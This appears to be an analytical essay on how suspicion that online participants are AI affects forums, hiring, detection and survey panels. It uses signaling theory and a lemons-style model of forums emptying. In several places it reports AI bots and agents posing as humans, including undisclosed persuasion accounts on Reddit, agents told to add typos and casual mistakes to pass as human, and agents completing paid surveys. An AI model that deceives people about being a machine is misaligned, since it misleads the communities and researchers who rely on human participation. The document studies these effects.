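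*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes growing Reddit communities devoted to opposing or defending AI, and insults such as "clanker" for a machine and "cogsucker" for a person attached to a chatbot. Where people have taken sides on AI, accusing someone of using it also marks them as belonging to the other side. The hostility may therefore continue even if they prove that they wrote the text themselves.

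### Moderators' detection work

Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) expected AI-generated content to cause problems, but some thought their existing methods would be enough. One r/changemyview moderator, for example, worried that AI would make trolling easier but thought the existing ways of dealing with trolls would be sufficient. About a year later, the Zurich accounts began posting there. They wrote relevant, mostly civil arguments rather than trolling in the usual sense, so methods for finding disruptive people were unlikely to catch them.

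Some of the moderators also thought AI could help non-native English speakers and revive inactive conversations. Banning all AI text would remove these benefits along with the spam, but if a forum allows some AI help, its moderators have to judge how much of a comment is the member's own. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research in which moderators made such judgments from context and rules of thumb, and spent considerable time doing so.

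Gilbert describes how AskHistorians moderators, who used to spend their time judging whether an answer showed expertise, must now also judge whether a human wrote it. These tasks can conflict because the community wants fluent, comprehensive answers, and a language model can produce them in seconds. Reddit's voting system makes the problem worse by favoring early answers, so a quick AI answer can collect votes while an expert is still writing.

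Moderators' mistakes do more damage than ordinary members' mistakes because moderators can ban people. Gilbert admits that the AskHistorians team has banned real people it mistook for bots. The community allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal, but some people who were wrongly flagged have left anyway.

Stricter moderators catch more bots but also ban more humans, while more lenient ones let through more AI text, which gives members better reason to suspect each other. Moderators have little evidence of how often they make either mistake, because undetected bots and wrongly banned members who never appeal leave no record of it. A forum could estimate both errors by having several moderators independently review a random sample of accounts, but moderators are already short of time.

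### The "dead internet" as a belief

The "dead internet theory" is the idea that machines now produce most of what people see online and that few users are real. In *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?*, Paul (2026) asks whether people will still be able to connect with other humans online as AI content spreads. People who believe the theory may behave differently even in places where it is false.

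The available estimates don't support the strong version of it. Besides the 5% for Reddit, Gilbert cites about 16% for the internet as a whole and up to 40% for LinkedIn. These are shares of content, estimated with imperfect detectors, but they are well below the average guess of 55% in Talker Research's 2026 poll about online interactions.

Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch article disagreed about Reddit. One belonged to a small Reddit group for players of a 15-year-old video game and had no doubt that its members were human, because they knew many of them well. Another replied that Reddit was "basically 95% bots" and advised checking some of those people. In a forum where most exchanges are between strangers, members have less personal knowledge of one another to allay such suspicion.

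Members who suspect that others are AI might keep posting but put in less effort. Suppose someone thinks a careful half-hour answer is worth writing if at least 20 people will respond with a vote or a comment, and expects 30 accounts to respond. They will write it if they believe 5% of those accounts are machines, which leaves about 28 people, but not if they believe 55% are, which leaves only about 13. A joke that takes a minute may be worth posting for one human response, so they keep posting jokes. If people decide this way, counting posts would miss much of the effect of the suspicion, and forums that depend on careful answers, such as AskHistorians, would suffer more than forums built on quick remarks.

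People who believe a forum is mostly bots could also become more willing to deploy their own, since they have less reason to feel that they are deceiving anyone. One Retraction Watch reader speculated that the Zurich researchers could have justified their experiment by showing that the forum was already full of automated manipulation, so theirs added little harm. Another reader strongly objected to outsiders deciding that a community is so rotten that they don't have to respect its rules.

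These effects are plausible, but no study seems to have tested whether believing the dead internet theory changes how much people write or how they treat each other. A survey that linked the belief to posting would not be enough to establish cause, because people who have become disappointed with social media may both post less and find the theory more convincing.

### Separating suspicion from AI's other effects

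A person may stop using a forum because ChatGPT answers their questions faster, because AI-written posts have made it unpleasant to read, or because they no longer believe that the other members are human. Only the last is an effect of believing that others are AI. Someone who leaves after being falsely accused is reacting to other people's suspicion and may not suspect anybody. Gilbert's examples of withdrawal follow false accusations, so they are evidence that accusations drive people away, but not that suspecting others does.

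*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* found that doubts about authenticity were the most prominent concern in the communities it studied, but it leaves open whether suspicion undermines them. AI was affecting those communities in several ways at once. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in mental health peer support, expected that widespread AI use would make members doubt even messages that humans had written. This worry is reasonable because members want to hear from someone who has suffered as they have, but the study did not measure whether AI use had this effect.

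*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) provides some evidence against the claim that chatbots have emptied forums where people seek information. It compared these communities with other Reddit communities and found no relative decline in questions, with estimates precise enough to rule out a fall of 8.3%. In a sample of 223,775 comments, it also found no sign that machine-written answers were increasing faster in the information-seeking communities. The study is less informative about suspicion, because if members of all communities became equally suspicious and posted less, the comparison would not show it.

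The forum that Chakraborty and colleagues built could provide a direct test with one change. Researchers would truthfully promise some participants that no AI agents were present and tell others that agents might be. A few threads would include agents to keep the second statement true, as in Farjam and Kirchkamp's design. Participants should be free to post nothing, and the topic should matter to them. The researchers could then compare only the all-human threads, looking at how many people posted, how much effort they put in, whom they answered and whether they returned.

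Such a test would need to be larger than the existing one. If 56% of people normally post a second time, reliably detecting a fall to 46% would take roughly 400 people in each condition, and more if people in the same thread influence each other. Researchers would also need to ask participants what they believed, since some would doubt the promise or suspect other members of pasting in text from a chatbot.

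## How people try to show that they are human

Nothing a forum member types can prove that a person typed it. People who expect to be suspected still try to give evidence, for example by leaving in a typo, mentioning their own lives or showing that they put effort into a reply. Economists worked out when such evidence is credible while studying how employers tell good workers from bad ones.

### When a signal deserves belief

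An employer can't see an applicant's ability, only what the applicant does. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of *signaling*, an action is informative about a quality such as ability if it is so much more burdensome for people who lack the quality than for those who have it that those who lack it don't bother.

Suppose two strong and eight weak applicants compete for a job worth $100 to each of them. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a strong applicant $10 worth of time and a weak one $40 worth, because the weak one needs longer to understand the task. The employer picks at random among those who send tailored letters. If only the strong applicants write them, each has a 50% chance of the job, worth $50, which is more than the $10 cost. A weak applicant who also wrote one would have a one-in-three chance, worth about $33, which is less than the $40 cost. The weak applicants therefore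 send a standard letter, and the employer always hires a strong applicant.

Now AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everyone. All ten applicants send one, so each has a 10% chance of being hired, and the employer hires a strong applicant only 20% of the time. A strong applicant's expected gain falls from $40 to $9, while a weak applicant's rises from $0 to $9.

The letter stopped working because it now cost strong and weak applicants the same. If AI had cut the cost to $1 for strong applicants only, the letter would have separated the two groups just as well as before. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill makes the related point that generative AI can blur differences in skill or make them clearer, depending on the conditions.

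People trying to prove they are human need a signal that distinguishes them from machines and from people passing off a machine's work. The signal has to be easy for people to produce and hard for machines, and few things that can be entered in a text box meet both conditions.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where workers apply for one-off tasks with a price and a short written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click, and employers could not see who used it.

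Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job post, with most of the weight on tailoring. Proposals copied almost word for word from one of the worker's earlier applications got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

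They then estimated how much employers valued tailoring relative to price, holding constant the worker's reputation, country and speed in finding the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. For jobs posted from late March 2024 on, the same difference in tailoring was worth $14.85, or 42% less. More than half the value remained, so the paper's summary is too strong in describing employers as willing to pay for tailored applications before language models "but not after".

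Other changes fit Spence's theory. Before ChatGPT, the same worker tended to tailor a proposal better when they spent longer on it, and better tailoring predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-tool proposals that took longer scored lower. After ChatGPT, the tailoring score no longer predicted five-star work.

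AI writing was not the only change between the two periods compared. The average job drew 63 applications in the second period, up from 29, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert partly dealt with this by counting only the applications they estimated each employer had considered.

Their figures on who gets hired come from a simulation. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability from the price and effort that worker chose, and then removed the written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognize the more able workers, who tended to have higher costs and so lost out when employers chose on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid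 less for worse work.

The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, but real employers still valued them to some extent in 2024 and can also look for other evidence, such as a short paid trial. The 19% and 14% therefore describe an extreme case rather than what has happened on the platform.

The shift toward price does appear in observed data from Upwork, a competitor. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analyzed contracts there and found that after ChatGPT's release, clients gave less weight to the information in workers' profiles and more weight to price in the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

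*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvement was in standardized passages that had little influence. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Applicants who write well therefore have more reason to show that they wrote their letters themselves.

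### Avoiding the style of a machine

Writers could try to show that they are human by avoiding words that readers associate with AI. The best-known example is "delve", which became far more common in research papers after ChatGPT appeared. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and a few similar words began to decline in April 2024, soon after they became notorious as signs of AI writing. Less notorious words that language models also favor, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. The paper concludes that people probably still used language models but avoided the words that would reveal it.

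*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favors another explanation, that newer models had stopped producing some of the words typical of AI. Of 17 such words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and 7 of those 11 had fallen below their 2021–2022 level by 2026. The study draws this conclusion because only some of the words declined. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) lists both explanations without choosing between them.

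The frequency of "delve" fell below its old level, which suggests that writers' avoidance of the word played some part. If models had merely stopped overusing it, its frequency should have returned to about what it was when people wrote everything. It could fall further if writers who used to like the word dropped it, or if models that now rarely produce it write a large share of the papers. Word counts can't settle this because they don't show who wrote what. Researchers could settle it by following individual authors who never use AI.

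The rise of the em dash is harder to reconcile with the idea that writers avoid what looks like AI. Most keyboards have no key for it, but language models produce it easily, and many readers now take it as a sign of AI. Yet *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that it had become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found the same in congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025. Some writers may well have given it up, but too few to offset the increase among others.

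One small experiment directly tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and told 12 of them that an AI detector would analyze the result. The warned writers copied from the chatbot almost as much as the others, and their texts did not differ on any measured feature. When 251 judges compared pairs of texts, they picked the warned writer's text as human 54% of the time. Tabach's test treats the 1,999 judgments as independent, although they concern only 41 texts, so two or three unusually good writers could have produced the difference. The writers also had nothing to lose if the detector flagged them.

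Students do have something to lose, but most of the evidence about them is anecdotal. A teacher quoted by Techdirt (2026) describes a student, long praised for her writing, who felt like a cheater because she had to learn how AI detection works to protect herself. Another student, who had been falsely accused, subscribed to several AI tools to study them and decided not to tell other professors what had happened. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, reports that some of the strongest writers are toning down their style. These accounts show that some students react in these ways, but they don't establish how common such reactions are.

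There is better evidence that people who use AI disguise it. Technical students surveyed for *The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning* said their usual method was to make subtle changes so that AI text would pass as their own. One student interviewed for *How University students in Bangladesh engage with ChatGPT* added examples from lectures "to make it more authentic". In *Cheat Codes*, Al-Sibai reports that some American students add typos to chatbot essays. No study seems to have measured whether honest workers use the same methods, adding mistakes or personal details to prove that they are human.

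Someone who wants to sound human also has to know what the reader thinks AI sounds like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared survey answers from 74 students in Vermont with 11,882 occasions on which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-generated. The students took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors, whose encyclopedia requires neutrality, took enthusiasm as one. Three editors placed about 70% of the flags, so the Wikipedia results largely reflect a few people's habits. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that readers often suspect AI when a text doesn't suit its setting, which would explain the contradiction. If so, a lively personal anecdote that reassures one audience would look suspicious to another.

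### The penalty for suspected AI help

Even before ChatGPT, people thought less of others they suspected of using AI-generated "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text and randomly gave some of them smart replies. Afterward, participants guessed how often their partner had used them. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative they rated their partner and the less close they felt to them, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's actual use.

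Actual use had the opposite effect. The researchers randomly assigned access to smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of the replies themselves. The replies made partners seem more cooperative and friendlier, probably because the suggestions were so positive in tone. Guesses about who was using them correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people were penalized without having used the tool. The result about suspicion is only a correlation, though, and a participant who found a partner cold might have suspected automatic replies for that reason.

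Labels avoid this problem, because the reader doesn't have to guess. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that when messages were labeled as written with AI help, people judged the senders as less warm and thought the messages revealed less about the senders' moral character. A later review, *Human 2.0?*, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the sense that the sender has handed over a personal effort. Signaling theory would predict this. A thank-you note is evidence of gratitude partly because an ungrateful person wouldn't take the trouble to write one.

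Readers often don't judge a message more harshly for possible AI use when it has no AI label. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people still form overly positive impressions of others from their messages, even though AI use is widespread. The LinkedIn study by Joos and colleagues likewise found no loss of trust when nobody had mentioned AI. Writers who insist unprompted that they didn't use AI may therefore make readers suspect that they did.

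### Why the signs stop working, and who pays

Suppose 20% of comments by people contain a typo but only 1% of comments by AI do. A typo is then good evidence that a person wrote the comment. Once AI users tell their programs to make typos in 20% of comments, a typo is no longer evidence either way. If people have meanwhile become more careful and make typos in only 10% of their comments, a typo suggests that AI wrote the comment.

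AI can easily copy the signals people use to show that they are human, because the instruction takes one line. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used chat agents told to write casually, make small mistakes and refer to everyday experiences. Readers are slower to adjust to this copying. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), participants often took emotion in health advice as a sign of a human author, which made them worse at telling who had written it.

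Detection software has the same weakness. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on research abstracts. The detectors frequently flagged abstracts that AI had only refined, which many rules allow, but caught fewer than 4% of the AI texts that another program had disguised. Someone who uses AI within the rules and doesn't hide it is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who cheats and disguises the text.

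People writing in a second language may be the most likely to be mistaken for AI. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) describes the best-known result, a 2023 finding that detectors flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI, but fewer than 10% of essays by native speakers. This is probably because writers with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words, as language models do. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns against overreacting to this finding because the dataset was small.

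In a much larger study, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) found that the problem depends heavily on the detector. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version that a professional native editor had corrected. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. The same corrections made a text look more like AI to some detectors and less like AI to others. A second-language writer therefore can't know whether paying an editor or leaving the mistakes in will help avoid a false flag.

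Human readers may also misjudge these writers, as Gilbert has seen on AskHistorians, though the experimental evidence is mixed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. The stakes are high for international students, who make up 24% of students in British higher education. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, argues that universities depend on these students' fees while treating them as the group most likely to cheat.

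Some of the accused offer a record of how they wrote the text. *Dream machine* (2026) mentions reports of students who documented hours of typing and 1,300 revisions to clear themselves. In Spence's terms, such a record is a better signal than a typo because it takes an honest student almost no effort if the software runs while they write, whereas a cheat has to spend an hour retyping the AI's essay with believable pauses and corrections. That difference disappears if a program can do the typing. Even if no program can, students who didn't record their drafting can't produce the evidence afterward, and those who did have to let a stranger see how they drafted. Formal proof of personhood would not help these students, since nobody doubts that they are real people.

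### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

People who think a machine is judging them change their behavior in nearly the opposite direction. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), 513 participants imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor valued analytical qualities over intuitive ones.

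The effect appeared in a dozen studies with more than 13,000 people. In one study, some participants first described themselves without expecting to be assessed. People who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical than this group did, so they were not just being more honest with a machine. When participants returned at least four days later and faced the other kind of assessor, their answers changed to match.

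A test with real job advertisements on Upwork gave a similar but weaker result. Among 278 freelancers who applied to organize an event, those who read that an AI would assess them rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a person (4.41 versus 4.02 on a scale from intuitive to analytical). Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment, and the question told applicants who or what would assess them and asked them to convince that assessor.

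In all these experiments, people were told who would judge them. The evidence about mere suspicion comes from a survey of 1,421 applicants who had played assessment games for a recruitment company without being told who or what would judge the results. Most leaned toward thinking an algorithm would, and those who suspected this more strongly also reported adapting more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1% and 2% of the differences in how much people said they had adapted.

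An applicant may have to satisfy both kinds of reader if a program screens the letters and a recruiter reads those that pass. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), the researchers' summary in Harvard Business Review, reports that candidates who believed an AI was evaluating them played down empathy, creativity and intuition. A recruiter who shares the Vermont students' idea of how AI sounds could think a letter written that way was machine-made. The applicant might also be wrong to assume that the program favors analytical people. Goergen and colleagues argue that people fall back on such beliefs when they know nothing specific about the AI, so an employer could probably reduce the distortion by telling applicants what the program scores.

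## When suspicion drives people out and when it does not

People who can't tell which other members are machines, and can't show that they are human themselves, can still leave. Each departure slightly raises the share of machines among the remaining members, which gives the next person more reason to leave. Economists have studied this kind of decline for more than fifty years, mostly in markets where buyers can't judge quality.

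### The market for lemons

In 1970, George Akerlof explained the problem through the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a "lemon" (a defective car), but buyers don't, so cars that look alike sell at the same price.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $10,000, spread evenly, and buyers value every car 20% more than its owner does. If buyers could see quality, every car would be sold. Since they can't, they offer $6,000, which is 20% more than the owners' average value of $5,000. Owners who value their cars at more than $6,000 keep them. The cars still on sale are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners, so buyers now offer $3,600, and more owners withdraw. The price keeps falling until no cars are sold.

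Buyers in this market judge each car by the average, as selectors did in the partner-selection game when they could not tell bots from humans. The owners of the best cars leave first because the average price undervalues their cars most. Something similar could happen in a forum, where the reward for contributing is attention and respect. When readers treat every long answer as probably machine-written, an expert loses more than a casual member. The expert is also more likely to have somewhere better to publish. Someone who runs a bot has little reason to leave, because its comments cost almost nothing.

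The comparison to lemons is imperfect because a lemon is a bad car, while the hidden bots in the partner-selection game were more generous than the humans. People may therefore leave a mixed institution to avoid bots that would have treated them well. They may also leave an institution with no bots because they wrongly suspect that some are present.

### A model of a forum that empties

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much members' beliefs affect whether they stay. A forum has 200 bots for every 1,000 potential members. Members value the forum at the share of participants they believe to be human, and they stay if that is more than the value of spending their time elsewhere, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across members. If they believe the forum is 70% human, it is worth 0.7 to them, and 70% of them stay.

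Let s be the share of potential members who stay. When their beliefs are accurate, the forum settles where

s = s / (0.2 + s)

which gives s = 0.8. If everyone is there at the start, bots make up 17% of participants, so 17% of members leave. The bots' share rises to 19%, a few more people leave, and the decline stops with 80% still there.

Now suppose members always believe that the AI share is twice its true value. The condition becomes

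s = 1 − 0.4 / (0.2 + s)

and no value of s satisfies it. However many people have already left, some of those who remain would rather go too.

| Round | Members remaining | True AI share | Believed AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 23% | 46% |
| 2 | 54% | 27% | 54% |
| 3 | 46% | 30% | 61% |
| 4 | 39% | 34% | 68% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% | 76% |
| 6 | 24% | 46% | 91% |
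| 7 | 9% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | – | – |

Members first estimate that a third of participants are AI. This is wrong at the start but becomes true by round 4 because so many people have acted on it. An administrator might mistakenly think the forum was stabilizing, because it loses 33% of its potential members in the first round but only about 7% in the fourth.

The forum would have survived if its members had overestimated the AI share by slightly less. If members put the share at 1.5 times its true value, 64% of them stay. At 1.8 times, 40% stay, and at any higher multiple everyone eventually leaves. A forum can therefore lose members gradually as suspicion grows and then collapse after a small further increase.

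### Why most forums do not empty

This model is too pessimistic about real forums. In the model, a forum where AI would make up 5% of participants if every member took part empties once members overestimate the AI share by more than about 5.3 times. Reddit hasn't emptied, even though respondents in the study by Yan and colleagues put the share of bots on social media at 32%, more than six times the 5% estimate that Gilbert cites for Reddit's content. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

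Changing one assumption at a time gives some possible reasons. In each row, members still believe the AI share is twice its true value.

| Change to the model | Members who stay |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Half as many bots | 77% |
| Members don't revise their first estimate when others leave | 67% |
| Bots leave in proportion to people | 67% |
| The best outside option is worth 0.5 instead of 1 | 100% |

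As people leave a forum, its AI share rises, but this can only drive out more members if they notice it. Most people who give up on a forum stop posting without saying so, and those who remain may never realize that the share has risen. Many bots also need a human audience, so their owners might move them once the people have gone.

The most important reason people put up with a lot of suspected AI is probably that they have nowhere better to go. Course credit may also have kept suspicious students in the test forum that Chakraborty and colleagues built.

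The model also leaves out a third choice, which is to stay and let AI do the work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who can make something by hand at a cost, generate it with AI for free, or leave the platform. The paper is not about suspicion, but adding this third choice to the forum example makes the outcome worse. Suppose members' beliefs are accurate, and half of those who lose interest hand their accounts to an AI instead of closing them. The share of members who still take part themselves then settles at 60% instead of 80%. The number of active accounts is the same in both cases, so an administrator who counted only accounts would miss the difference.

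*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes a platform's gross participation, N, from its verified size, ρN, where ρ is the share of activity that the platform can credibly authenticate as real and of high quality. AI agents can easily increase N. If ρ falls at the same time, the platform can grow while becoming less useful to the people on it. The paper's theory predicts that high-quality participants will leave such platforms or retreat to private channels, but the paper has no data on how many do.

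### Whether it matters who takes part

How much people lose when some participants are machines varies between institutions. The forum model can include this by adding a weight w for how much of the institution's value depends on the participants being human, and a factor k for how much members overestimate the AI share:

share who stay = 1 − w × k × (true AI share)

In the example where the forum emptied, w was 1 and k was 2. If w falls to 0.5 and k stays at 2, the forum keeps 80% of its members, the same share it would keep if they cared fully but had accurate beliefs. If w is 0, nobody leaves, whatever they suspect.

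Friendship is close to one end of this scale. Someone who discovers that a friend of two years was a program has lost most of what they valued, even if they enjoyed every conversation. Peer advice also depends heavily on the adviser's own experience. People join a political deliberation partly to learn what other citizens think and to persuade them, so they gain less from talking to a machine, which can't vote.

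Suspected AI participation gives traders little reason to leave a busy stock exchange. A share is the same whether a person or a program sells it, and the exchange's clearing system ensures delivery, so the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller. Traders may even welcome machines that offer better prices. They have reason to care what the other side knows and whether its orders are honest, but those worries apply to human professionals too. In one laboratory experiment, price bubbles were smaller when an algorithm might have been trading.

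People in the same institution also differ in how much suspected AI participation matters to them. If those most wary of AI leave a forum first, as the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests they might, the decline slows because the remaining members are less wary. The forum survives, but its membership becomes less representative. This matters a great deal in a forum for deliberation, but hardly at all in one for troubleshooting printers.

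People sometimes leave a platform after AI arrives for reasons other than suspicion. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) cites Goldberg and Lam's finding that when a stock-image marketplace admitted AI-generated pictures, sales of other images fell by 28%. Photographers could leave such a marketplace because of lost sales, without suspecting anybody. The paper also cites research by Peukert and colleagues, which found that photographers whose pictures had been included in an AI training dataset left their platform at a higher rate and uploaded less, evidently because of how their work was being used.

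People can also leave a site because they use a chatbot instead. *Good Question!* (2026) reports that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's programming communities had no comparable drop. Burtch and colleagues, who made the comparison, note that the Reddit communities have stronger social ties. Chatbots may be less able to replace a community that people visit for each other's company, but such a community also has more to lose if members begin to doubt that they are talking to humans.

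### Digg's relaunch

Bots appear to have destroyed the community at Digg, a once-popular site where users submit links and vote on them. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the brand in 2025. The new site opened to the public on January 14, 2026 and shut down on March 14 (TechSpot, 2026). Explaining the decision in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still ranked links from Digg highly. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside detection tools, but could not keep up. Mezzell wrote that when a site can't trust its votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

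The same statement gives a second reason, people's loyalty to the communities they already had elsewhere. Digg's message on X that day, reproduced by PC Gamer (2026), mentioned only this kind of problem, not bots. It said the company hadn't found "the right product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people want. Rose later described weak usage and AI-powered spam as hitting at the same time, according to a summary of his podcast in TheTVDB's *Hard Truths*.

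These accounts don't establish that members left because they suspected each other. The bots were real, and on a site that ranks links by votes, fake votes make the front page worse even for readers who suspect nothing. The company also shared the distrust that Mezzell describes. If managers can't tell which votes are real, they can't tell whether people like the product, and investors have less reason to fund it for another year. An institution can close for this reason even while its human members are content to stay.

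The bots were probably more dangerous to Digg because it was new. In the forum model, if members overestimate the AI share by half and there are again 0.2 bots per potential member, a forum that starts with all its potential members keeps 64% of them. One that starts with fewer than about 16% loses everyone, because the bots outnumber the people. A new site could fail under conditions that an established rival would survive. Digg's spammers also wanted to influence Google's search results more than to reach readers, so they had little reason to leave when people did.

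Digg came back in May 2026 as a site that finds stories by following about 1,000 known people on X, so it no longer has to work out which of its own voters are real (Engadget, *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*).

### Online research panels

Researchers often buy survey answers from online panels, which pay people small sums to take part. The researchers suspect AI, while respondents, who are paid for each survey, have little reason to care whether other respondents are machines.

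The alarm grew in November 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood published a program that could complete surveys by itself. He wrote in his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". His demonstration did not show how many respondents were already using such a program.

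Later studies disagree about how common AI agents are in online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as AI agents, but 1% or fewer on every other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person. If its tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the humans online too, agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants, still well above the first study's figures.

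The survey company Prolific funded the first study and developed its detection tool, which is a conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in trials the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The studies may also have counted different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a panel. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is useful because a test for AI-written text can flag a person who pasted in one answer. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural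 Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question.

At least one group of researchers suspected bots on weak evidence. Patterns in response times led Van der Stigchel and colleagues to suggest that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that those patterns did not establish the presence of bots. They stand by their general warning and show that bots can complete such experiments.

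If 1% of a panel's respondents are AI agents, and a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2.4% of humans, about seven in ten of the respondents it flags will be human. A researcher who refuses to pay anyone the test flags will mostly be punishing real people, and careful respondents may decide the work isn't worth the risk.

Lower pay could drive out the same people. Suppose a researcher would pay $4 for a genuine response but expects 20% of responses to be worthless, so offers $3.20. Someone who values their time at $3.50 stops taking part, while a bot that costs a few cents to run continues. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, will test how pay and bonuses affect who enters a survey and whether people use AI to answer it. Until its results are available, this part of the lemons argument remains untested for panels.

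Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the platform with the worst figures in Prolific's study, permanently closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason, so we can't conclude that the platform failed because bots drove researchers away. MTurk also sold simple data work to companies, and AI can now do some of that work directly. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentions a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of MTurk's workers were using AI to do their tasks.

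Researchers had also been moving away from MTurk for years, largely because of bad data from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that MTurk fell out of favor as Prolific and CloudResearch offered better quality controls. It also describes Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English trying to earn money from surveys. Prolific, a competitor, says that a good response from MTurk cost about twice as much as one from a better-vetted platform by 2023, and about 16 times as much by 2026.

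Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who could not tell one car from another, researchers can tell panels apart and move to the one they trust more. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says that the company had more than 200,000 participants in 2026. He has good reason to present the company as healthy, and the number can't establish growth without earlier figures, but buyers have clearly not abandoned online panels altogether. Rothschild and colleagues worry about "reputational spillover", in which researchers stop distinguishing between panels and distrust all of them because one has bots. The lemons argument would then apply to the whole industry.

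### Markets where people trade beside bots

People still buy and sell shares on the major stock exchanges, although programs do much of the trading there. Researchers can study newer markets more closely because their transactions are public. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) studied Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency token. Its data include a flag for traders who bypass the site's graphical interface, which usually means that a program places their orders. Bots and apparently human traders bought the same tokens. Tokens with a larger share of trades by unflagged traders were more likely to "graduate", meaning they attracted enough money to move to a larger exchange.

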